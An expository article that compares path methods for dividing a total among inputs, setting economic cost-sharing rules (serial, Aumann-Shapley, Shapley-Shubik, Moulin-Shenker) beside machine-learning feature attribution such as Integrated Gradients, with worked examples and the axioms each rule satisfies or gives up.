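# Serial cost sharing and non-straight paths in feature attribution: which axioms each one gives up

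## What is a path method, and why do economics and machine learning share it?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. For example, when an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for "fireboat", an attribution method assigns each pixel a share of that score. Cost sharing is an older problem from economics, in which several agents want different amounts of goods that one facility produces, and the total cost must be divided among them. Researchers in both fields use path methods. A path method moves all the inputs from a reference point to their actual values along some route, and credits each input with the change in the function's value that its own movement causes along the way. Different routes generally give different credits.

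In the economists' version, agents 1 to $n$ have demands $q = (q_1, \ldots, q_n)$, and their shares must add up to $C(q)$, where $C$ is the cost function. In the machine-learning version, $F$ is the model (say, its score for one class), $x$ is the input with features $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and $x'$ is the baseline, the reference input at which the path starts. The credits must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame something for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what happens in its absence. They suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text.

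| | Cost sharing | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to divide | $C(q)$, with $C(0) = 0$ | $F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Recipients | agents with demands $q_i$ | features with values $x_i$ |
| Baseline | zero demand | a chosen input $x'$ |
| Behaviour of the function | never falls as a demand rises | may rise or fall |
| Sign of the credits | never negative | either sign |

Cost sharing is therefore attribution with a baseline of zero and a function that never decreases, which is how Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) define it in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the last two rows of the table matter a good deal when someone tries to apply a theorem from one column to the other.

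A path method goes directly from $x'$ to $x$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, reject the shortcut from the left column to the right that subtracts the cost shares at $x'$ from those at $x$. This subtraction is equivalent to going from $x'$ back to zero and then out to $x$, so the credits depend on how the function behaves in regions that have nothing to do with the change from $x'$ to $x$.

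### The path integral

A purchasing example from Sun and Sundararajan shows why path methods integrate partial derivatives instead of evaluating them at a single point. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by the partial derivative of spending at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, which is 44.5 more than the actual rise, because the partial derivatives are much larger at the final values than at the initial ones.

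A path method uses the slopes along the whole route. Let $\gamma(t) = (\gamma_1(t), \ldots, \gamma_n(t))$ be a path, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The credit to input $i$ is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt .$$

Here $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the function changes when only input $i$ changes, evaluated at $\gamma(t)$, the point the path has reached at time $t$. The factor $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the rate at which input $i$ is changing at that time. Their product is the rate at which input $i$ is changing the function, and the integral adds this up over the path. Any part of the path where input $i$ stays constant adds nothing to its attribution.

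Sun and Sundararajan interpret the path more concretely by approximating it with a staircase of tiny steps, each of which changes one input and holds the others fixed. Each step is a small counterfactual that shows what changes if only that input moves a little, and an input's credit is the total change over its own steps. They also point out that the speed of movement along the path, even if it varies, doesn't affect the credits, because they depend only on the set of points on the path.

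The credits always add up to the right total. Sum the formula over all inputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt = F(x) - F(x').$$

The middle step uses the chain rule, and the last uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. Together they prove the fundamental theorem for line integrals. The argument does not depend on the shape of the path.

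A path method needs the partial derivatives to exist along nearly all of the path, and neural networks have kinks where they don't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The straight line runs along the kink, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it and integrated gradients is undefined. A path that bends off the kink would give defined attributions.

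### The basic axioms

There is no independent record of the true credits, so nobody can check a set of credits against them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their empirical tests could not separate a bad attribution method from a bad model or from the side effects of feeding the model altered images. They therefore turned to axioms, as economists had long before. Six axioms come up constantly.

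- Completeness: the credits add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Economists call this budget balance, and the reason for it there is that the shares have to pay the bill. For a model it gives the size and sign of each credit a meaning, which counts when the output is itself a quantity, such as an insurance premium.
- Linearity: the credits for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the credits for $F$ plus $b$ times the credits for $G$. If a model averages several smaller models, its credits should be the average of theirs. Cost sharing gets by with additivity, the case $a = b = 1$, for which Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, give the bookkeeper's reason: if cost splits into labour and raw materials, one should be able to share out each part separately and add.
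- Dummy, also called Sensitivity(b): an input on which the function does not depend gets zero credit. In cost sharing this is the principle of no cross-subsidy. It is not beyond dispute, since a post office that charges the same for rural and urban letters knowingly departs from it.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same credits. Training can settle on different internal parameters for what is mathematically one function, and an explanation of the function should not vary with that accident.
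- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, then that feature gets non-zero credit. There is nothing else that could have made the difference.
- Symmetry preservation: two inputs that can trade places without changing the function, and that have equal baselines and equal values, get equal credit. They play the same part, so no reason exists to favour one.

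Well-known methods fail some of these axioms, even ones that look obvious. The raw gradient at the input is an example. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and caused the whole change. The path integral includes the slope between 0 and 1, so it gives $x$ full credit.

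Implementation invariance fails in a different way, when the credits depend on how a network computes the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi consider Deep SHAP, a method that divides credit layer by layer through a network, on the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with all inputs at 1 and all baselines at 0. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, the credits are $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, they are $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$.

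Path methods satisfy the first four axioms for any path that depends only on the baseline and the input. The calculation above shows completeness. Linearity holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. It also requires that the path not depend on the model, since otherwise $F$, $G$ and their weighted sum might each have a different path. A dummy input has a zero derivative everywhere, so its attribution is zero. The attributions don't depend on how a network computes the function, because the formula contains only the function's derivatives.

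Sundararajan and colleagues derived Sensitivity(a) from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the derivation works only for some paths, including monotone ones, on which no input reverses direction. For a counterexample on a non-monotone path, let $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. Only $x_1$ differs between the two, and the output goes from 0 to 1. Suppose the path raises $x_2$ to 1, moves $x_1$ from 0 to 1, and then lowers $x_2$ back to 0. The output stays at 0 while $x_1$ moves, because the factor $1 - x_2$ is zero, and rises only on the last leg. The method therefore assigns the full credit of 1 to $x_2$, although $x_2$ ended where it began, and none to $x_1$.

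Even some monotone paths violate symmetry preservation. The two inputs play identical roles in $x_1 x_2$, but a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ that moves $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a credit of 0 and $x_2$ a credit of 1.

### The straight path and the one-at-a-time paths

The simplest path is the line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. Every input moves at constant speed and all of them arrive together. The speed of input $i$ is then $x_i - x_i'$, which comes out of the integral:

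$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

In economics this is the Aumann-Shapley rule, named after the value that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1974 for games with a continuum of tiny players. Samet and Tauman write it as a price per unit of good $i$, equal to the good's average marginal cost along the line from zero to the full demand. It is as though the facility produced the whole order in small batches, each with the same mix of goods, and charged each batch at its current marginal cost. The rule was first used in telephone billing. Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed it for setting rates, and Cornell University adopted it for its internal bills.

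In machine learning the same formula is Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for deep networks. With a black baseline, the points on the line are dimmer versions of the photograph, and IG averages the gradient over them. They report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough for this average. On the firm's purchases, the straight path gives about 8.58 to the amount, 62.33 to the price and 15.08 to the exchange rate, which do add up to 86.

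The other classical choice switches the inputs from their baselines to their final values one at a time, in some order. Each input's credit is the change in $F$ when it switches, so no gradient is needed. A single order treats the inputs unequally, so the Shapley-Shubik rule averages the credits over all $n!$ orders. A random-order rule generalizes this by allowing unequal weights on the orders. The idea goes back to Shapley's 1953 value for cooperative games, which gives each player the average amount they add to the players who joined earlier. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), Shubik recalls suggesting a reinterpretation of Shapley's axioms in 1962. Sundararajan and Najmi call the machine-learning counterpart of the Shapley-Shubik rule Baseline Shapley.

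Geometrically, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box. The straight path is the diagonal through the interior, and the one-at-a-time paths run along the edges. Sundararajan and Najmi link the two by cutting every feature into $m$ small slices, treating each slice as a separate player, and averaging over random orders of all the slices. As $m$ grows, nearly all of the resulting paths stay close to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the credits approach those of the straight path.

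An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which have too many possible orders to list, and even one order takes 10,000 calls to the model. The inputs at the corners of the box also mix pixels from the photograph with black ones. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that a network might respond to such unfamiliar inputs in ways that distort the credits, but they don't measure this.

Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, connects the paths to a simpler problem, rationing. Suppose agents have claims on a single good and only part of the total claimed is available. A rationing rule fixes how much each agent gets for every available amount, so as the supply grows from nothing to the total, the allocation traces a path from zero to $q$. Rationing in proportion to claims traces the straight path. Serving the agents in random order traces the one-at-a-time paths. Equal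 rations, capped at each agent's claim, trace the serial path, on which all inputs move at the same absolute speed and each stops when it reaches its final value. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, compare the three resulting rules, all of which satisfy additivity and dummy.

Those two axioms explain why path methods are so prominent in economics. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves directly that every cost-sharing rule satisfying both is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. Sun and Sundararajan used this framework to explain changes in known quantities such as an advertiser's spending. Sundararajan and colleagues then applied it to deep networks and made a uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients that later authors had to correct.

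### A worked example

Let $F = x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,2)$. The function goes from 0 to 4, so there are 4 units of credit to divide. The partial derivatives are $x_2^2$ for the first input and $2 x_1 x_2$ for the second.

On the straight path $\gamma(t) = (t, 2t)$ the speeds are 1 and 2, and the credits are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 (2t)^2 \cdot 1\,dt = \frac{4}{3}, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 2 \cdot t \cdot 2t \cdot 2\,dt = \frac{8}{3}.$$

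If $x_1$ moves first, the product stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_1$ gets no credit. Moving $x_2$ then raises the output from 0 to 4, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to $x_1$.

| Path | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 4 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley-Shubik) | 2 | 2 |

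Every row adds up to 4. The rows differ only in how they split the interaction, the part of the change that neither input can produce alone, which in this function is the whole change. Sun and Sundararajan use Stokes' theorem to make this precise. For two inputs, the credit $x_2$ gets on one path minus its credit on another equals, up to sign, the integral of the mixed derivative $\partial^2 F / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$ over the area between the paths. The mixed derivative measures how much one input's effect depends on the level of the other. Here it is $2x_2$, and its integral over the triangle below the diagonal is $4/3$, which is how much more $x_2$ receives when $x_1$ goes first ($4$) than on the straight path ($8/3$).

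If a function is a sum of one-variable functions, the mixed derivative is zero and every path gives the same credits, so the choice of path only affects how credit for interactions is divided. For the plain product $x_1 x_2$, the mixed derivative is constant, so the triangles on either side of the diagonal contribute equally and the straight path agrees with the Shapley-Shubik rule. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two rules agree for all baselines and inputs only when $F$ is a sum of one-variable functions and products in which no variable has a power above one. The square on $x_2$ is enough to make them differ.

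Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for a product of powers of the inputs, each measured from its baseline, the straight path divides credit in proportion to the exponents, here one third and two thirds, whereas the Shapley-Shubik rule always divides it equally. They find the equal split naive because, for $x_1^{100} x_2$ with both inputs going from 0 to 2, it gives $x_2$ half the credit even though $x_2$ is only one of the 101 factors. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. The straight path gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller input along the whole path and so determines the minimum, while the Shapley-Shubik rule gives each input half. They regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective.

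The argument from exponents also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If we replace $x_2$ with its square, $y = x_2^2$, the function becomes $x_1 y$, the input becomes $(1, 4)$, and the straight path now gives 2 to each input. Its credits change because a path that is straight in one encoding is curved in the other. The Shapley-Shubik credits are 2 and 2 in both encodings, because they depend only on the values of $F$ at the corners of the box.

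## How does the serial rule divide a cost?

The serial rule began with homogeneous goods, the case where cost depends only on the sum of the demands. Scott Shenker proposed it in 1990, and Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, analysed it in the form that economists still use. Write $c(z)$ for the cost of producing $z$ units in total, and number the $n$ agents from the smallest demand to the largest, so that $q_1 \le q_2 \le \ldots \le q_n$. The shares then come out in steps:

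1. Suppose everyone wanted only $q_1$. The cost would be $c(nq_1)$, and each agent pays an equal part of it. Agent 1 owes nothing more.
2. Now raise the other $n-1$ agents to $q_2$. The total becomes $q_1 + (n-1)q_2$, and these $n-1$ agents split the increase in cost equally. Agent 2 owes nothing more.
3. Raise the remaining $n-2$ agents to $q_3$, let them split the next increase, and continue until agent $n$ pays alone for the last one.

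Take $c(z) = z^2$ and three agents with demands 1, 2 and 3. They want 6 units, which cost 36.

| Step | Total output | Increase in cost | Who splits it | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 9 | agents 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 16 | agents 2 and 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 11 | agent 3 | 11 |

Agent 1 pays 3, agent 2 pays 3 + 8 = 11, and agent 3 pays 3 + 8 + 11 = 22. Proportional sharing would charge everyone the average cost of 6 per unit, so the agents would pay 6, 12 and 18.

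### The same shares from a path

In coordinates, the serial path of equal rations is $\gamma_i(t) = \min(t, q_i)$. When goods are homogeneous, the partial derivative of the cost is the same for every agent, namely $c'$ at the current total, so the path integral becomes

$$x_i = \int_0^{q_i} c'\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n \min(t, q_j)\Big)\,dt .$$

In the example, $c'(z) = 2z$. Up to $t = 1$, all three demands grow, the total demand is $3t$, and each agent pays $\int_0^1 6t\,dt = 3$. From $t = 1$ to $t = 2$, the total is $1 + 2t$, and agents 2 and 3 each pay $\int_1^2 (2 + 4t)\,dt = 8$. From $t = 2$ to $t = 3$, the total is $3 + t$, and agent 3 pays $\int_2^3 (6 + 2t)\,dt = 11$. These amounts must match the last column of the table because, while $m$ agents' demands are growing, the total demand grows $m$ times as fast as each of them, so each of those agents pays $1/m$ of the increase in cost.

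The straight path gives the proportional shares. The total at time $t$ is $6t$ and agent $i$ moves at speed $q_i$, so agent $i$'s share is $\int_0^1 12t\,q_i\,dt = 6q_i$. Agent 1 keeps buying until the end of this path, where the marginal cost reaches 12, whereas on the serial path it stops when the total is 3 and never pays a marginal cost above 6.

### Whom the rule protects

If agent 3 raises its demand from 3 to 10, the total cost rises from 36 to 169. Under proportional sharing, agent 1's bill rises from 6 to 13 and agent 2's from 12 to 26, although neither has demanded more. Under the serial rule, they still pay 3 and 11, and agent 3 pays the other 155. Their shares don't change because agent $i$'s share in the integral stops accumulating at $t = q_i$, and until then $\min(t, q_j)$ equals $t$ for any agent $j$ who demands more than $q_i$, no matter how much more.

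This independence of larger demands and the requirement that equal demands get equal bills are enough to determine the formula. Since agent 1's bill can't depend on how far the others' demands exceed $q_1$, we can compute it as though everyone demanded $q_1$, in which case each agent pays $c(nq_1)/n$. The same reasoning then gives agent 2's bill, then agent 3's, and so on.

When marginal cost is rising, the path also caps each agent's bill. The total quantity at time $t$ can't exceed $nt$, so agent $i$ pays at most $\int_0^{q_i} c'(nt)\,dt = c(nq_i)/n$, which is what it would pay if everyone demanded $q_i$. For the three agents the caps are 3, 12 and 27. De Frutos (1998), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale*, calls this cap the unanimity cost bound and credits it to Moulin. The cap applies even to the largest demander, although that agent pays more than it would under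 proportional sharing.

With economies of scale, the inequality reverses. Early units cost more than later ones, and $c(nq_i)/n$ becomes a minimum. De Frutos uses $c(z) = \sqrt{z}$ with demands of 3, 9 and 18. Proportional sharing charges about 0.55, 1.64 and 3.29, while the serial rule charges 1.00, 1.79 and 2.69. Extra demand from the others still cannot change the smallest agent's bill, but that bill is nearly twice the proportional one. The serial rule therefore protects the smallest agent from growth in others' demand, but whether it also gives that agent a low price depends on the shape of the cost function.

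De Frutos objects that the serial rule gives the largest saving to the smallest demander, who contributes least to the economies of scale. In the example, the smallest demander saves the most only relative to the cost of being served alone, where the savings are 42, 40 and 37 per cent. Agent 3 saves the most in absolute terms. The article's alternative, the decreasing serial rule, starts with the largest demander, who pays $c(nq_n)/n$. This rule can overcharge small agents. With demands of 50 and 3, the second agent pays 2.28, although serving that agent alone would cost 1.73. It is also not a monotone path method, because it uses the cost of 100 units when the agents want only 53.

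### What happens when agents choose their demands

Moulin and Shenker also studied what agents would demand if they knew how the bill would be split. They assume a fixed group of agents and a technology that turns one input into one output with decreasing returns, so that each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. Preferences must be monotonic (more output is better, a higher bill is worse) and convex (a mixture of two equally good combinations of output and bill is at least as good as either). Under these conditions, the serial rule produces a dominance solvable game. This means that if agents discard every demand that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and repeat this with the demands that remain, they arrive at a single outcome. That outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own demand alone. In addition, no group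 can make all its members better off by changing their demands together. No other smooth cost-sharing mechanism has a unique Nash equilibrium for every combination of such preferences.

To illustrate the elimination with two agents, let $c(z) = z^2$, and suppose agent 1 values each unit at 4 and agent 2 at 8.

- An agent's next unit never adds more than $4q$ to its own bill, where $q$ is what it already demands. Agent 1 therefore gains by asking for at least 1, and agent 2 by asking for at least 2, whatever the other does.
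- Once agent 2 is sure to ask for at least 2, agent 1 is the smaller demander and pays $c(2q)/2 = 2q^2$. Its best demand is exactly 1.
- With agent 1 at 1, agent 2's next unit costs it $2(1 + q)$, so it asks for 3.

The bills are 2 and 14, which leaves agent 1 with a net benefit of 2 and agent 2 with 10. Under proportional sharing, however, the only equilibrium has agent 2 asking for 4 units and agent 1 for none, because agent 2's demand raises the average cost to the most agent 1 is willing to pay per unit.

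The theorem doesn't guarantee that the serial equilibrium is efficient, and here it isn't. The combined net benefit is 12, compared with 16 under proportional sharing. Agent 2 could pay agent 1 to withdraw, and both would be better off. The equilibrium is guaranteed to withstand joint changes by groups that coordinate their demands, but not by groups whose members also pay each other.

The serial rule is also vulnerable to secret transfers of the good itself. De Frutos notes that the rule suits only facilities that can monitor each user's consumption, because users can gain by averaging their demands. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 3 together owe 25. If both report a demand of 2 and then move one unit between themselves, they owe 24, and agent 2 pays 12 instead of 11 despite an unchanged demand. Proportional sharing avoids this problem because a group's bill depends only on its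 combined demand.

Decreasing returns are also essential. De Frutos proves that when costs are strictly concave, a smooth mechanism in which agents always pay more when they ask for more must either be dictatorial or lack a Nash equilibrium for some preferences. With such costs, the serial rule still has at least one equilibrium if agents value output in money terms, as in the two-agent case above, whereas proportional sharing can have none.

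This is a strong argument for the serial rule when people decide what to order. It doesn't apply to feature attribution, because features such as pixels don't make decisions.

### Goods that are not interchangeable

When each agent wants a different good, cost no longer depends on a simple sum of demands, so the step-by-step formula does not apply. The path is still defined, and Friedman and Moulin keep its coordinates $\min(t, q_i)$ and apply the usual path integral. The path is piecewise linear, and if demands are ordered from smallest to largest, its corners are $(q_1, q_1, \ldots, q_1)$, then $(q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_2)$, and so on up to $q$.

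For $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1, 2)$, the path runs along the diagonal to $(1, 1)$, after which only $x_2$ moves:

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt + \int_1^2 2t\,dt = \frac{2}{3} + 3 = \frac{11}{3}.$$

The straight path gave $4/3$ to input 1 and $8/3$ to input 2. The serial path gives input 1 a share that is 1 less. This difference is the integral of the mixed derivative $2x_2$ over the triangle between the two paths, whose corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Input 1 gets less because $x_1$ stops increasing when $x_2 = 1$, before $x_2$ reaches the values at which $x_1$ has the largest effect.

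"The same absolute speed" requires a common unit. Homogeneous goods have one because the cost function adds the demands together, but different kinds of goods don't. If we count the second good in pairs, the function becomes $4x_1 y^2$, the demands become $(1, 1)$, and the serial path is the diagonal all the way. The shares become $4/3$ and $8/3$, so changing the unit quadruples agent 1's share.

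No extension of the serial rule can be both additive and independent of the units in which goods are measured. Kolpin proved this in 1996, as Téjédo and Truchon (2001) recount in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts*. For example, two plants each face demand for 2 units of the first good and 1 of the second. Plant A's cost is $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, and the serial shares are 7 and 2. Plant B's cost is $(x_1 + 4x_2)^2$. If we measure its second good in quarter-units, the goods become homogeneous with demands of 2 and 4, and the serial shares are 8 and 28. A scale-invariant extension must give the same shares in the original units. But the serial path for plant A gives shares of 16 and 20 when applied to plant B. To get both plants right, the path has to depend on the cost function, and the rule is then no longer additive.

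Scale invariance only concerns changes of unit, like kilos to tons. In *Ordinal cost sharing*, Sprumont (1998) proposed a stronger requirement called ordinality, which says that shares should stay the same under essentially any increasing transformation of the measuring scale. Wang and Zhu (2002) note in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* that the straight path is scale invariant but not ordinal. This is why replacing $x_2$ with its square changed the straight-path credits for $x_1 x_2^2$.

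### Which rule is the "Moulin-Shenker rule"?

The literature uses the names of these rules inconsistently. Friedman and Moulin's additive extension is called both the Friedman-Moulin rule and, in Sprumont (2010), *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, the serial cost-sharing method. The "Moulin-Shenker rule" is usually a different extension to unlike goods, which Sprumont analysed in his work on ordinality. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, uses the name in this sense, and it was still in use in 2007, when *Social Choice and Welfare* published *The Moulin-Shenker rule*. However, Truchon and Téjédo (2002), in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule*, apply the same name to the original formula for one good.

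| Rule | What each agent wants | Additive? | Independent of units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original serial rule | some of a common good | yes | yes, with one unit for all |
| Friedman-Moulin | one good of its own | yes | no |
| Moulin-Shenker, in Sprumont's sense | one good of its own | no | yes |
| Axial serial | one good of its own | no | yes |
| Path serial | a list of goods | no | yes |

The Moulin-Shenker rule in Sprumont's sense is also a path integral, but its path depends on the cost function. Koster writes it as a differential equation. As long as agent $i$ hasn't received its full demand,

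$$\gamma_i'(t) = \frac{1}{\partial_i C(\gamma(t))},$$

where $\partial_i C$ is the marginal cost of good $i$. An expensive good moves slowly and a cheap one quickly. The rate at which agent $i$ runs up its bill is marginal cost times speed, which is always 1, so everyone still waiting for output spends money at the same rate. Friedman and Moulin's path equalises quantities per unit of time, and this one equalises spending.

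Suppose a plant makes two chemicals at cost $2x_1 + 8x_2 + x_1 x_2$. Agent 1 wants 2 litres of the first and agent 2 wants 1 litre of the second, so the total cost is 14. The marginal costs are $2 + x_2$ and $8 + x_1$, and the two agents pay at the same rate along the line $x_2 = x_1/4$. When agent 1 has its 2 litres, agent 2 has half a litre. The cost so far is 9, so each has paid 4.5. Agent 2 pays the remaining 5 alone, which makes the bills 4.5 and 9.5. The Friedman-Moulin rule gives 5.5 and 8.5 if we measure both chemicals in litres, but 4.5 and 9.5 if we measure the second in quarter-litres. The Moulin-Shenker bills are the same in either unit.

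The Moulin-Shenker rule is not additive. Split the plant's cost into labour, $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$, and materials, $x_1 + 7x_2$. Applied to each part separately, the rule charges agent 1 a total of 3.5 + 2 = 5.5, instead of the 4.5 it charges for the whole cost. The totals differ because the path for labour alone is the diagonal, along which the two marginal costs rise together, while the whole cost has a different path.

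In return, the rule keeps the protection in a form that makes sense for unlike goods. Litres of different chemicals are hard to compare, so Sprumont compares bills. If agent 2's bill is at least as high as agent 1's, a further rise in agent 2's demand must not change agent 1's bill. Koster points out that the Friedman-Moulin rule fails this "serial principle". If agent 2 raises its order from 1 litre to 2, agent 1, who already had the smaller bill, pays 6 instead of 5.5. Under the Moulin-Shenker rule, agent 1 still pays 4.5. Friedman and Moulin's path protects an agent only against those who demand a larger quantity, in whatever units the goods are measured.

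The Moulin-Shenker rule requires marginal costs that are bounded away from zero, but both marginal costs of $x_1 x_2^2$ are zero at the baseline. Every curve $x_2 = k\sqrt{x_1}$ with $k > 0$ then solves the rule's equation. At $(1, 2)$, $k = 2$ gives shares of 2 and 2, while $k = 1$ gives $1/2$ and $7/2$, and the rule doesn't determine which division to use.

Sprumont's other ordinal extension, the axial serial rule, ranks agents by stand-alone cost, the cost of serving each of them alone. It reduces the other agents' demands until their stand-alone costs match the smallest one, splits the cost of that reduced order equally, and then continues as in the original formula. For the two chemicals, it gives the same shares as the Moulin-Shenker rule, but the three extensions generally differ. For a cost of $x_1 + x_2 + x_1^2 x_2$ and demands $(1, 2)$, agent 1 pays 1.50 under the axial rule, 1.67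 under Friedman and Moulin's rule and 1.79 under the Moulin-Shenker rule.

Téjédo and Truchon generalise the axial rule to agents who each want several goods, such as gas in summer and gas in winter. Such an order can shrink in different ways, since one customer might rather give up summer gas while another would cut both seasons in proportion. Their path serial rule therefore takes each agent's preferred way of shrinking an order as an input. This is the "path" in the rule's name, and the rule doesn't integrate marginal costs along it. Truchon and Téjédo show that an agent who asks for more can end up with a smaller bill, unless the larger order lies on the agent's own path.

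## Which axioms separate the serial rule from its rivals?

By Friedman's representation theorem, every cost-sharing rule that satisfies additivity and dummy corresponds to a monotone path, along which no demand shrinks, or to a mixture of such paths. The theorem applies when cost functions are smooth and never fall as a demand rises, and when the rule never gives anyone a negative share. The serial rule, the Aumann-Shapley rule and the random-order rules all satisfy additivity and dummy, so economists need further axioms to tell them apart.

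### Why additivity and dummy lead to paths

The reasoning is easiest to follow when goods come in whole units. Wang proved the whole-unit version in 1999, and Moulin and Vohra's *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (2003) derives it from a more general result about network flows. Their argument has four steps.

1. Break the cost into fixed fees. Any non-decreasing cost function is a sum of fees, each of which falls due once demands reach some region and stays due as they grow. Suppose two agents want one unit each, and the cost is 1 for agent 1 alone, 2 for agent 2 alone and 5 for both. This is a fee of 1 if anyone orders, another fee of 1 if agent 2 orders, and a fee of 3 if both do. By additivity, a rule that divides every such fee also divides every cost.
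2. Treat the shares as a flow. Draw a grid of all demand combinations from zero to $q$, with an arrow for each one-unit increase in one agent's demand. For a fee of 1, the shares are non-negative and add up to 1, whatever the region. Moulin and Vohra prove that the shares therefore correspond to one unit of flow from zero to $q$, and that the flow entering a region pays that region's fee.
3. Decide who pays for each arrow. If a fee depends only on whether agent $i$ has reached its $k$-th unit, everyone else is a dummy, so agent $i$ pays all of it. The flow along any arrow that raises agent $i$'s demand must therefore count towards agent $i$'s share.
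4. Split the flow into routes. All the arrows point towards larger demands, so the flow is a weighted average of routes from zero to $q$. On each route, an agent pays for the cost increases that its own steps cause.

In the two-agent example, the only parameter left to choose is the fraction $p$ of the flow that raises agent 1's demand first. Agent 1 then pays $1 \cdot p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$. Larger demands allow many more paths, and with continuous demands the average may include infinitely many.

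The third step depends on the dummy axiom. Moulin and Vohra show that without it, a rule can charge each cost increase to any agent, including one whose demand did not change. One such additive rule divides the bill in proportion to the demands, regardless of how much each good costs to make. They also show that, for additive rules, dummy is equivalent to a seemingly weaker axiom, which says that if all agents but one are dummies, the remaining agent pays everything.

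The ban on negative shares matters too. A rule that doubles the serial shares and subtracts the straight-path shares is additive, satisfies dummy and divides the whole cost. But for $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$, agent 1's share is $2 \cdot \frac{1}{3} - \frac{4}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}$ and agent 2's is $\frac{14}{3}$. No average of monotone paths can give a negative share when the cost is non-decreasing, because an agent's steps along a monotone path never lower such a cost.

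### Four further axioms

Friedman and Moulin consider four axioms besides additivity and dummy. Here $A_i(q; C)$ is agent $i$'s share, and $Q$ is the sum of the demands.

- Scale invariance: changing the unit of a good does not change the shares. If we multiply each demand $q_i$ by a positive number $\lambda_i$ and use the cost function $C^\lambda(z) = C(z_1/\lambda_1, \ldots, z_n/\lambda_n)$, which describes the same physical costs, then $A_i(\lambda q; C^\lambda) = A_i(q; C)$ for every agent.
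- Demand monotonicity: if $q_i$ rises and nothing else changes, $A_i(q; C)$ does not fall.
- Upper bound for homogeneous goods: if $C(z) = c(z_1 + \ldots + z_n)$, then $A_i(q; C) \le c(nq_i)$. An agent never pays more than the entire cost of supplying everyone with the amount that this agent wants.
- Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods: if $C(z) = c(z_1 + \ldots + z_n)$, then $A_i(q; C) = q_i\, c(Q)/Q$. Everyone pays the same price per unit.

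The upper bound here must be looser than the unanimity bound $c(nq_i)/n$, because Friedman and Moulin's theorem covers every non-decreasing cost function and the serial rule satisfies the unanimity bound only when marginal cost is rising.

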